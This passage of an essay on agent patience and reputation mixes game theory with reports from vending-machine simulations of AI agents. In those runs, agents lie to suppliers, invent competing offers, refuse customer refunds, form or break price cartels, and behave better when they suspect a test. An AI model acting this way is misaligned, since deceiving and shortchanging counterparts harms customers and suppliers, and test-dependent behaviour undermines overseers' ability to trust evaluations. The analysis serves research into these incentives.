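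It is uncertain whether a real scoring scheme would have this effect. The experimenters gave the model w as a number in the prompt, as others did with discount factors in the pricing experiment, and the model might not infer a short horizon from a bonus plan.

A patient company can't solve the problem just by passing its patience on to the agent. At a w of 0.05, the model still bluffed on 57% of hard tasks when its reputation was fragile. The company could instead score the agent on the accuracy of its reports, for example by penalising it by the square of the gap between its stated confidence and the result, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. On a hard task, truthfully reporting 15% confidence would bring an average penalty of 0.13, and claiming 85% would bring 0.62. But an agent that also earns fees would still bluff if the fee outweighed the penalty, and the company could score only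 the tasks that users had delegated.

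## AI agents scored on one year's profit

The pricing and confidence experiments gave language models their patience as a number. A company is more likely to give an AI agent a profit target for the year. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, sets this kind of target in its simulation *Vending-Bench 2*. A language model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine in San Francisco for one simulated year. It finds wholesalers online, negotiates with them by email, stocks the machine, sets the prices and pays a fee of $2 a day. The run ends early if the model fails to pay the fee for more than 10 days in a row.

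The model works for a fictional company, Vendings and Stuff, which has machines in various locations. Under its instructions, only its bank balance after one year counts, and unrealised profits don't. A dollar therefore adds the same amount to its score on day 10 as on day 364, and nothing after day 365. Vendings and Stuff would presumably still want customers after the year ends, so the short horizon comes from the score rather than the principal's interests.

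In Backlund and Petersson's original *Vending-Bench* (2025), a second AI agent already stood in for the person who fills the machine and collects the cash. Version 2 has simpler scoring, so that agents know exactly what to optimise. Its world is also less friendly, because some suppliers overcharge or switch the goods, reliable ones go out of business, and unhappy customers ask for refunds. In the Arena version, several models run machines at the same location. They can email and trade with one another, but each is scored separately.

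### Broken truces and unpaid refunds

In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 competed in the Arena with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, a Chinese model. Sol finished with about $7,400, Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200. The models often agreed to stop undercutting one another. Opus 5 broke 11 of these agreements, Sol two and Kimi K3 one, according to the Japanese technology site TechFeed. Opus 5 abandoned one agreement with Kimi K3 without telling it for a week, while both rivals undercut Kimi K3. Without being asked, Opus 5 also became a wholesaler and offered rivals bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices.

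The number of price truces a model breaks is a poor measure of bad conduct, because sellers who agree not to undercut each other are forming a small cartel. A model that breaks such an agreement lets down its rivals but gives customers a lower price. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 recognised such agreements could violate the Sherman Act, the American law against price-fixing, and later colluded anyway.

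One price agreement shows how little a model risked by breaking it. *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian account of a TechCrunch report, describes three models that were all buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. Sol proposed that nobody sell them for less than $2.15. The others agreed, and Sol immediately charged $2.14. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. It sent Sol an angry email but promised not to report it to management. When Opus 5 then cut its own price to $2.14, Sol demanded that management fine or disqualify it.

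Suppose the three machines share customers equally when their prices are the same, and the cheapest machine otherwise gets them all. At $2.15, each model earns about 22 cents for every customer who buys from any of them. If Sol undercuts the others for a day, it earns 64 cents per customer, about 42 cents more. If the others only match its price the next day, Sol earns a third of a cent less per customer than it would have under the truce, and losing the one-day gain takes about 127 days. Sol would lose it in two days if they dropped their prices to $1.50, but Opus 5 responded mildly, which made breaking the truce profitable.

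The two leading models differed more sharply on refunds. Opus 5 paid customers only $8.54 in refunds over six runs, according to TechRepublic. Reported figures for the same runs show that it approved 10% of refund requests, while Sol approved 71% and paid about $655. Sol still won. According to the same figures, a model could gain at most about $424 a run by refusing refunds, which is about 6% of Sol's final balance.

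### Why bad conduct paid all year

Good behaviour brings few later rewards in this simulation, so there are few for a deadline to cut off. Sales depend on factors such as the day of the week, the season, the weather and the price, and Andon Labs doesn't list the machine's reputation among them. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) notes that Arena customers almost always choose the cheapest option. Сизов reports that management sent the same noncommittal reply to every complaint and never intervened.

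The later loss L in the condition for keeping a promise is therefore close to zero. Refusing a refund is profitable on any day of the year, and would be just as profitable if the business never ended.

Lying to a supplier can be most profitable at the start of the year. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a run in which Claude Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda. On day 6, it told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00, a discount it had requested from its own supplier but not received. The new supplier matched the false price. If the machine sold 20 sodas a day and the supplier kept that price, the lie would save $7 a day, or about $2,500 by the end of the year. The same lie would save at most $49 if told a week before the end.

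Other lies came later. On day 200 of another run, Opus 5.5 took the prices it had paid, lowered them by about a fifth and presented the results as its previous distributor's prices. Grok 4.7, from xAI, misquoted one wholesaler's price to another on day 303. To exclude honest slips of memory, Andon Labs counts a false figure as a lie only if the true one was in the text the model was working from, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up.

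These examples show that misconduct began long before the deadline, but they are too few to show whether it became more common as the deadline approached. Opus 4.8 kept notes with names such as "endgame_plan", but an honest agent would also need a plan for the last weeks, because unsold stock is worth nothing on day 365. A better test would measure, for each month, lies as a share of negotiations and refused refunds as a share of refund requests.

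### One deadline, different conduct

All the models had the same deadline, so the deadline alone cannot explain why they behaved so differently. Claude Opus 4.6, tested in February 2026, got a 40% discount from a supplier after saying that it bought more than 500 units a month exclusively from them. It had also been buying from competitors, and it placed only one more order with that supplier. It also promised a refund that it never sent. Its review of the year listed "Refund Avoidance" among its successes, according to Claude World, a site about Anthropic's models.

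Opus 4.8, released in May, still joined price cartels, but Andon Labs found no case of it deceiving anyone. In June, Fable 5 again made up competing offers, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026). It was also the only model to propose price-fixing in five Arena runs against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

| Model | Conduct | Average balance when playing alone |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Lied to suppliers, avoided refunds, organised a cartel | $8,018 |
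| GPT-5.5 | Quoted true prices to suppliers | $7,524 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Invented competing offers, ignored refund requests, joined cartels | $11,182 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Never lied | $15,515 |
| GPT-6 Sol | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it had not paid for | $14,428 |
| Grok 4.7 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, refused most refunds | $10,537 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Lied to suppliers, refused refunds, rejected cartels | $9,235 |

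Astra told no lies and had the highest balance of these seven, so a high score doesn't require dishonesty. The models also had much more to gain from running the machine well. Epoch AI, a research group, cites an estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in the year, roughly four times Astra's result.

Since the task and the horizon were the same, the differences in conduct must come from the models or from chance. Chance could explain some of them because most averages come from five or six runs. In 24 further runs of other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally prone to collude, a gap at least that large in either direction would occur about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more opportunities to collude, but Andon Labs found that its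 emails were also more than twice as likely to be about coordinating prices.

The change from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 is harder to explain by chance. Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games, while Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and never took part. But the two models faced different rivals, who may have made different offers.

A difference in ability could also look like a difference in honesty. Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as its predecessor, Opus 4.7, and accepted prices about twice as high. A model that hardly bargains has fewer chances to invent a competing quote. But lack of skill can't explain why Astra was truthful, since it was also skilled, or how the models handled refunds, which takes no skill. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each received hundreds of refund requests for faulty items, and GPT-5.5 paid all of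 them while Opus 4.7 paid none. That difference most likely comes from training.

A trained disposition may still vary between settings. TechFeed points out that five days before the July results came out, Anthropic reported that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deception among its recent models. That rate came from Anthropic's own audits, in which the model was not competing to make money.

### Permission, penalties and suspicion

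Besides the deadline, the instructions have included the phrase "do whatever it takes" (quoted in Claude World), which a model could easily read as permission to lie. The competing models received the same instructions, so the phrase alone can't explain why Sol paid refunds and Opus 5 didn't, but it may explain why so many models misbehave. To separate its effect from that of the deadline, researchers would have to remove the phrase and keep the deadline.

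The models' reasoning suggests that expected penalties affect their behaviour. Agents in the Arena can report one another for unfair behaviour. Opus 4.8 considered this before it joined a price agreement, decided that the rules did not prohibit coordinating prices, and raised its main drink prices by about 34%. In another case it turned down a similar deal as risky and probably against the rules. Andon Labs concludes that fear of consequences held it back, whereas the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had given ethical reasons. Before making one proposal, Fable 5 reasoned that the worst its rival could do was ignore it. An agent that behaves well only out of fear will probably behave worse once it learns that management never acts.

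Some models also suspected that they were in a simulation. Fable 5 thought it could reasonably skip a payment "since customers are part of the simulation anyway". Such a belief shortens an agent's horizon more than any instruction, because simulated customers cease to exist when the test ends. It can also make an agent too cautious. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) recounts that Claude Fable 5.2 remembered the paper describing the benchmark. It suspected a trap when a supplier went bankrupt and took customers' complaints for test questions. It placed only small orders, which didn't qualify for wholesale prices, and paid about 40% more for the same goods. It came 12th with $9,628, while Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with $16,484. Weak bargaining and trouble remembering things also contributed to this result.

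Suspicion of being tested also affects some models more than others. Peralice's *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026) reports a test of whether models take forbidden shortcuts. When an added line told the model that it was in a benchmark measuring its behaviour, Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's audits, which found that believing it was being tested shaped a choice by the model in 32% of transcripts for Opus 5 and 36% for Opus 5.5. Two models could therefore behave differently in the vending simulation because one reacts more strongly to the idea that it is being watched. That difference would still come from training, but the better-behaved model might not be more honest with real customers.

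### A version without an end date

Researchers could measure the effect of the deadline by telling an agent that the run will end on a random day in the second or third year, and comparing its first-year conduct with that of an agent that has the usual deadline. Or they could keep the one-year run but have Vendings and Stuff sell the machine as a going concern on day 365, with the sale price counting towards the score. That price should depend on what the next operator actually earns from the same customers and suppliers, not on the past year's profit, which the agent could inflate by refusing refunds, just as the cheap batteries inflated profit in the phone shop.

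Neither change would reveal much unless customers also remembered how the agent had treated them. Suppose a customer buys one drink a week, on which the machine earns 65 cents, and leaves for good if the agent refuses a refund of $2.15. Three lost sales cost $1.95 and four cost $2.60, so refusing pays only when three or fewer purchases remain. If the buyer of the business pays in full for customers' future purchases, the four combinations give these predictions for an agent that cares only about its score:

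| | Score ends on day 365 | Business sold as a going concern |
|---|---|---|
| Customers forget | Refuses refunds all year | Refuses refunds all year |
| Customers remember | Refuses only in the last three weeks | Never refuses |

If a model paid refunds for 49 weeks and then stopped, but kept paying them when the business was for sale, the deadline would be the cause. If it refused refunds from the first week in all four versions, neither the deadline nor the lack of penalties could explain it, and researchers should look at its training or the wording of its instructions. If it paid refunds throughout in every version, its disposition to pay them would be strong enough to outweigh the incentive to raise its score.

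The test would be affordable. Andon Labs reports that a year's run costs about $104 in fees with GPT-6 Sol and $476 with Opus 5.5. Twelve runs of each version would cost about $5,000 in total with Sol and $23,000 with Opus, not counting the cost of the next operator. Researchers could make the same changes to *AutoVend* (2026), in which one agent manages 20 machines with a shared warehouse. But four of the five models tested did worse than a simple rule for reordering stock, and an agent that struggles to keep its machines full may plan little for its reputation.

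A model that recognises the benchmark would still expect its customers to disappear at the end, whatever its instructions said about a sale. Real customers would solve this problem. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI agents start real businesses and compete to make the most profit. One business, Santa Picked Up, has made four sales and lost $177, and many others have sold nothing. The businesses would need far more customers before anyone could tell whether the agents look after their reputations.

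## Hiring an agent more patient than oneself

In most of the earlier cases, the danger was that an impatient principal would make its agent impatient too. But an impatient principal may also gain by appointing an agent more patient than itself, because counterparts give better terms to someone who will keep a promise.

Suppose again that the bracket supplier's harder terms would cost a company $10,000 a year. If the company's yearly discount factor d is 0.5, it keeps its promise only if breaking it would save $10,000 or less. Suppose also that there is a one-in-five chance that another firm will offer to save the company $40,000. The company would accept, and the supplier would lose $75,000 on unsold brackets. A supplier who knows this adds $15,000 to the price to cover its expected loss.

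A purchasing agent with a d of 0.95 would keep the promise even if breaking it saved as much as $190,000. If the company puts such an agent in charge, the supplier can drop the extra $15,000 from its price. The company gives up a one-in-five chance of gaining $30,000, which is the saving from breaking the promise minus the cost of the harder terms that would follow. The agent therefore costs the company $6,000 on average and saves it $15,000. But if the other firm's offer arrives, the company would gain $30,000 by overruling its agent, and a supplier who expects that will leave the $15,000 in the price.

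### Central bankers

Governments have the same problem with inflation. *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy* (Barro and Gordon, 1983) considers a government that can print more money than people expect. Surprise inflation lowers unemployment for a while and reduces the real value of the government's debts. The American government owed about $1 trillion in 1981, so it gained about $10 billion from each percentage point of surprise inflation. But people understand the temptation and come to expect inflation, so the country ends up with high inflation that surprises no one. A promise of zero inflation would be better if people could believe it.

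How low a promise people can believe depends on the government's patience. Call M the inflation rate when nobody trusts the government, and π the rate it promises. In the model, the cost of inflation rises with its square, while every point of surprise brings the same benefit. Breaking the promise therefore gains the government an amount proportional to (M − π)². People then expect M for one year before they trust the government again. This costs it an amount proportional to M² − π², weighted by d because it comes a year later. At the lowest believable promise, the gain and the loss are equal:

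(M − π)² = d × (M² − π²).

Dividing both sides by M − π and rearranging gives π = M × (1 − d)/(1 + d). If M is 10%, a government with a d of 0.5 can promise inflation no lower than 3.3%, while one with a d of 0.9 can promise inflation as low as 0.5%. Barro and Gordon expect high inflation in wartime partly because a government at war discounts the future more.

These figures depend on the public forgiving a broken promise after one year. If people never forgave, even a government with a d of 0.5 could keep inflation at zero. Barro and Gordon had no satisfactory way to say how long the distrust would last.

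Rogoff's *Social Institutions for Overcoming Monetary Policy Credibility Problems* concludes that appointing a central banker with an exceptionally low discount rate can be beneficial. If the government with a d of 0.5 lets a banker with a d of 0.9 control the money supply, inflation falls from 3.3% to 0.5%, and the loss it causes falls by a factor of about 40. Long terms of office are one way to lengthen a banker's horizon.

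An earlier paper, Rogoff's *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (1985), recommends a banker who dislikes inflation more than society does. This banker has different aims from the government but may be just as impatient. In the model above, a banker who thinks inflation twice as harmful as the government does would halve M from 10% to 5%, even with a d of zero. But this banker also responds badly to large shocks, such as a jump in oil prices, so employment varies more than it should. Rogoff shows that the ideal banker's extra dislike of inflation is large but finite.

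A company could similarly choose a purchasing agent that dislikes breaking promises, regardless of the consequences. That agent would be reliable even in the last month before the owner sold the business, unlike an agent that was patient but scored only on the owner's gains. But it might also keep buying brackets for a discontinued product in order to keep a promise.

### A patient negotiator

Bargaining theory gives an exact value for patience. *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (Rubinstein, 1982) analyzes two people who take turns proposing how to divide a sum until one accepts the other's offer. Each round of delay makes the sum worth less to both of them.

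Let x be the share that the first mover keeps when it makes an offer, and y the share that its opponent keeps when the opponent makes one. Their discount factors per round are d₁ and d₂. The opponent accepts an offer if it is worth at least as much as waiting a round to make its own, so the first mover offers exactly that: 1 − x = d₂y. By the same reasoning, 1 − y = d₁x. Solving the two equations gives

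x = (1 − d₂)/(1 − d₁d₂).

Suppose a company and a supplier are dividing $100,000, the company moves first, and the supplier has a discount factor of 0.9. If the company negotiates for itself with a factor of 0.7, it gets 0.1/0.37, or about 27%. If it sends a delegate with a factor of 0.95, it gets 0.1/0.145, or about 69%. The two sides agree in the first round, so the company gains about $42,000 without waiting.

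The supplier loses the same $42,000. A patient central banker leaves both the government and the public better off, but a patient negotiator only moves money from one side to the other. The supplier therefore has a reason to hire a patient delegate of its own:

| Company's negotiator | Company's share if the supplier's factor is 0.9 | Company's share if the supplier's factor is 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
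| Factor of 0.7 | 27% | 3% |
| Factor of 0.95 | 69% | 17% |

If both sides appoint more patient delegates, the company gets 17%, down from 27% when neither does. But if it alone dismissed its delegate, it would get only 3%. This resembles a commitment race, in which each side tries to appear more willing to wait than the other.

People don't bargain exactly as the formula predicts. *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Bargaining Model* gave players unequal discount factors and found that fairness, learning and rational calculation all affected the outcome. Players tended to refuse unequal offers. If the supplier's sales manager refuses 31% out of pride, the company's delegate will be willing to wait, but the company loses 30% of the value with every round. After three rounds, even a 69% share is worth less to the company than 27% would have been at the start.

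In another version of the model, each round costs each side a fixed sum. The first mover gets everything if its cost is the lower one, but only an amount equal to its opponent's cost if its own is higher. If a round costs the company $300 in staff time and the supplier $200, the company would get $200 of the $100,000. With an AI agent that costs $5 a round, it would get the whole sum. No real negotiation would be so lopsided, but this advantage is easier to obtain than the previous one. The company's haggling really has become cheaper, so it doesn't have to convince the supplier that its agent will ignore its wishes.

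### Delegation that others can see and the principal can't undo

*Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* traces the use of commitment devices to Thomas Schelling's work of the 1950s, and gives the example of a player who has an agent play the game under an irreversible instruction. The instruction has to be irreversible because the principal will often want to change it later. The other side also has to know about the instruction, or they will bargain as if it did not exist.

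In *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, Fershtman and Judd (1987) study how owners set the pay of managers who compete with one another. When companies compete by choosing how much to produce, owners reward managers for an extra unit by more than the profit it brings, so managers produce more. When companies compete on price, owners reward an extra unit by less than its profit, so managers are less eager to undercut rivals. An owner may therefore want an agent who is tougher or gentler than the owner, depending on how rivals will respond.

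These contracts affect rivals only if the rivals know about them. Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, finds that a secret contract can't serve as a commitment if the principal and agent have the same preferences over income and effort, and everyone knows that some contract solves the usual problems of motivating the agent. When these conditions fail, secret contracts may have some effect. Fershtman and Kalai (1997), in *Unobserved Delegation*, find that the benefit of delegating depends on whether the principal gives the agent incentives or instructions, whether the game is repeated, and how likely the other side is to observe the arrangement.

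Suppose the company in the bargaining example announces that its agent has a discount factor of 0.95, but can secretly tell the agent to accept whatever the company itself would accept. The supplier rejects the agent's demand for 69% and offers it 19%. An agent with that discount factor would reject anything below about 66%. The company would accept the 19%, because waiting a round to get 27% is worth no more to it if the supplier keeps treating it as impatient. A supplier who expects the secret instruction will therefore treat the agent as no more patient than the company.

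An AI agent whose prompt the company can rewrite at any time meets neither condition. The supplier sees the agent's messages but not its prompt, and even if the company shows the supplier a prompt, the supplier can't tell whether the agent is using it. The company can also replace the prompt in seconds or make a deal with the supplier directly.

Critics raised the same objection to independent central banks. According to Rogoff, they regarded the central bank as a "mere veil", since the government would overrule it in any serious disagreement. Only the government's concern for its own reputation would then keep inflation low. Likewise, if a company refrains from rewriting its agent's prompt only to protect its reputation, the agent's conduct depends on the company's patience, and the agent's own patience adds nothing.

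Rogoff replies that overruling a central bank takes time. A legislature has to hold hearings and debates, and surprise inflation has only short-term effects, so even a commitment that the legislature can later revoke is useful. A company could create a similar delay by having an outside host keep the agent's prompt, show it to suppliers, and accept changes only after 30 days' notice. That is long enough if the rival firm's offer of cheap brackets lasts two weeks. The agent would need the sole right to place or cancel orders for brackets, since otherwise the company could bypass the agent.

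This lock is dangerous if the agent makes mistakes. An agent that orders ten times too many brackets shouldn't be able to continue for a month. The host could let the company stop the agent immediately, but then bar the company from replacing it or buying brackets any other way for 30 days. The company could then prevent a disaster, but it would gain little by stopping the agent to take the cheap offer.

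Training may be a more lasting commitment than a prompt, because most companies can't retrain the model they use. But the supplier still has to know what the training achieved. Matthew Canzoneri objected that the public can never be certain of a central banker's preferences. Rogoff answered that the public can at least sort candidates into groups by their careers, friends and past statements. Suppliers could judge a model in the same way if they dealt with it when it acted for many companies. But in the experiments described earlier, a discount factor in the prompt changed how models set prices, so suppliers can learn little from a model's name unless the model stays patient even when its principal instructs it not to.

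### A reputation for toughness

Patience can also make a threat worth carrying out. Suppose a chain has a shop in each of 20 towns. Each year, a rival in one more town decides whether to open a shop. If the rival stays out, the chain earns $200,000 there that year. If the rival opens and the chain accepts it, the chain earns nothing and the rival earns $50,000. If the chain starts a price war instead, it loses $100,000 and the rival loses $50,000. For simplicity, each town's profit counts only in the year its rival decides.

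Leaving aside the last town for now, suppose that later rivals stay out if the chain has always fought and open if it has ever given in. Giving in saves $100,000 now and costs $200,000 in every later year. The formula for keeping a promise also applies to this threat, because both involve accepting a loss today to influence what others do later. The chain should fight if d is at least G/(G + L), which is 100,000/300,000, or one third. An owner with a d of 0.3 would let the first rival in, while an agent with a d of 0.9 would start a price war.

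The last town raises the same problem as the phone shop's known last day. The chain has no reason to fight there, and in strict theory the same reasoning then applies to each earlier town, back to the first, so no rival should fear a price war. The economist Reinhard Selten called this the chain-store paradox because real rivals who had watched a dozen price wars would probably expect another.

*Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) resolves the paradox by assuming that rivals see a small chance that the chain enjoys price wars and always fights. If the chain ever gives in, rivals learn that it is an ordinary company, and all later ones open. An ordinary chain therefore fights to avoid being found out, and rivals who understand this don't test it. With the payoffs above and a 10% chance that the chain enjoys fighting, the first 17 rivals stay out. Even if the chance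 is one in a thousand, rivals stay out while more than ten towns remain.

Kreps and Wilson find that an ordinary chain gives in to the first rival if it is too impatient, with a discount factor below a limit that here is again one third. A company that would have accepted competition can therefore prevent it by appointing a patient agent.

Levine and Fudenberg (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, prove a more general result about a long-lived player who meets a series of short-lived opponents. If the long-lived player could publicly commit to one fixed course of action, it would choose the one that earned it the most. As long as opponents see some chance that the player is already committed to that course, a sufficiently patient player can earn nearly as much as it would by publicly committing.

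Wolitzky (2024), in *Reputation Effects in Repeated Games*, gives a short proof that can be illustrated with the chain. Suppose now that the number of towns is unlimited. A rival opens only if it thinks the chance of a price war is at most one half. If a war follows, the rivals' belief that the chain always fights must at least double, because a chain of that kind was certain to fight. Three wars raise the belief from 10% to at least 80%, so no further rival opens. A chain that always fights therefore has at most three price wars, however suspicious or hopeful its rivals are.

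In the worst case, the wars come in the first three years. With a d of 0.9, the chain's profits are still worth as much as a steady $119,000 a year, and with a d of 0.99, $191,000. With a d of 0.5, they are worth less than nothing, and the chain would do better to give in. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* doubted that a reputation for carrying out threats would often be worthwhile, because an agent loses something each time it carries one out. But against short-lived opponents, a patient agent may have to take that loss only a few times.

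Opponents who stay around are harder to deter. In a second model by Kreps and Wilson, a single rival returns repeatedly and has its own reputation to protect. Both sides keep fighting in the hope that the other will give in first, as in a game of Chicken. Two impatient owners who both appoint patient agents could end up in a long price war that the chain's owner would never have started. Wolitzky adds that the general result can fail when both players are equally patient, even if they want the same outcome.

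Fighting may also put the chain out of business. *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2024) studies games in which the players' actions affect the chance that the game ends for good. It finds that this can make a reputation useless even to a patient player.

### When fair dealing pays better

Levine and Fudenberg's result favours whichever reputation is most profitable, which in many businesses is a reputation for honesty. Pei (2023), in *Reputation Effects under Short Memories*, uses the example of a seller whose customers decide whether to trust it. Suppose the seller earns $100 from a trusting customer if it works carefully and $130 if it cuts corners, but nothing if customers distrust it because it is known to cut corners. If it could publicly commit to one or the other, it would choose careful work and earn $100 rather than nothing.

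Toughness is the better reputation for an agent that gains when others give up, as the chain does when its rivals stay away. Fair dealing is better for an agent that, like the seller with its customers, gains when others choose to trust it.

Pei proves that a patient seller can earn nearly the full reward for careful work even if each customer sees only how often the seller did careful work in its last few sales. A longer record can make customers worse off. If they see one careless job among the last 20, they may put the chance of another today at only 5% and trust the seller anyway, so the seller can do one careless job in every 20 without losing their trust.

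Pei assumes that a seller gains less from cutting corners when customers trust it than when they are wary. Wolitzky describes a model by Liu and Skrzypacz that assumes the opposite. In that model, the seller behaves well until its visible record is clean, cheats the customers who now trust it, and starts again. An AI agent that receives larger orders as its ratings improve is closer to this second case. Patience alone would not stop it from cheating once the orders were large enough.

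A purchasing agent has reasons to want a reputation for fairness, so that suppliers make offers, and for toughness, so that they lower their prices. Suppose each deal creates $10,000 of surplus. A fair agent takes half, and every supplier accepts. A tough agent refuses any deal that gives it less than $8,000. Toughness earns more only if more than 62.5% of suppliers accept. Steel bracket makers with plenty of other customers would mostly walk away, so a patient agent would do better to be fair to them. A farm that sells nearly all its milk to one supermarket would probably accept, so a more patient agent would have more reason to hold out on the supermarket's behalf.
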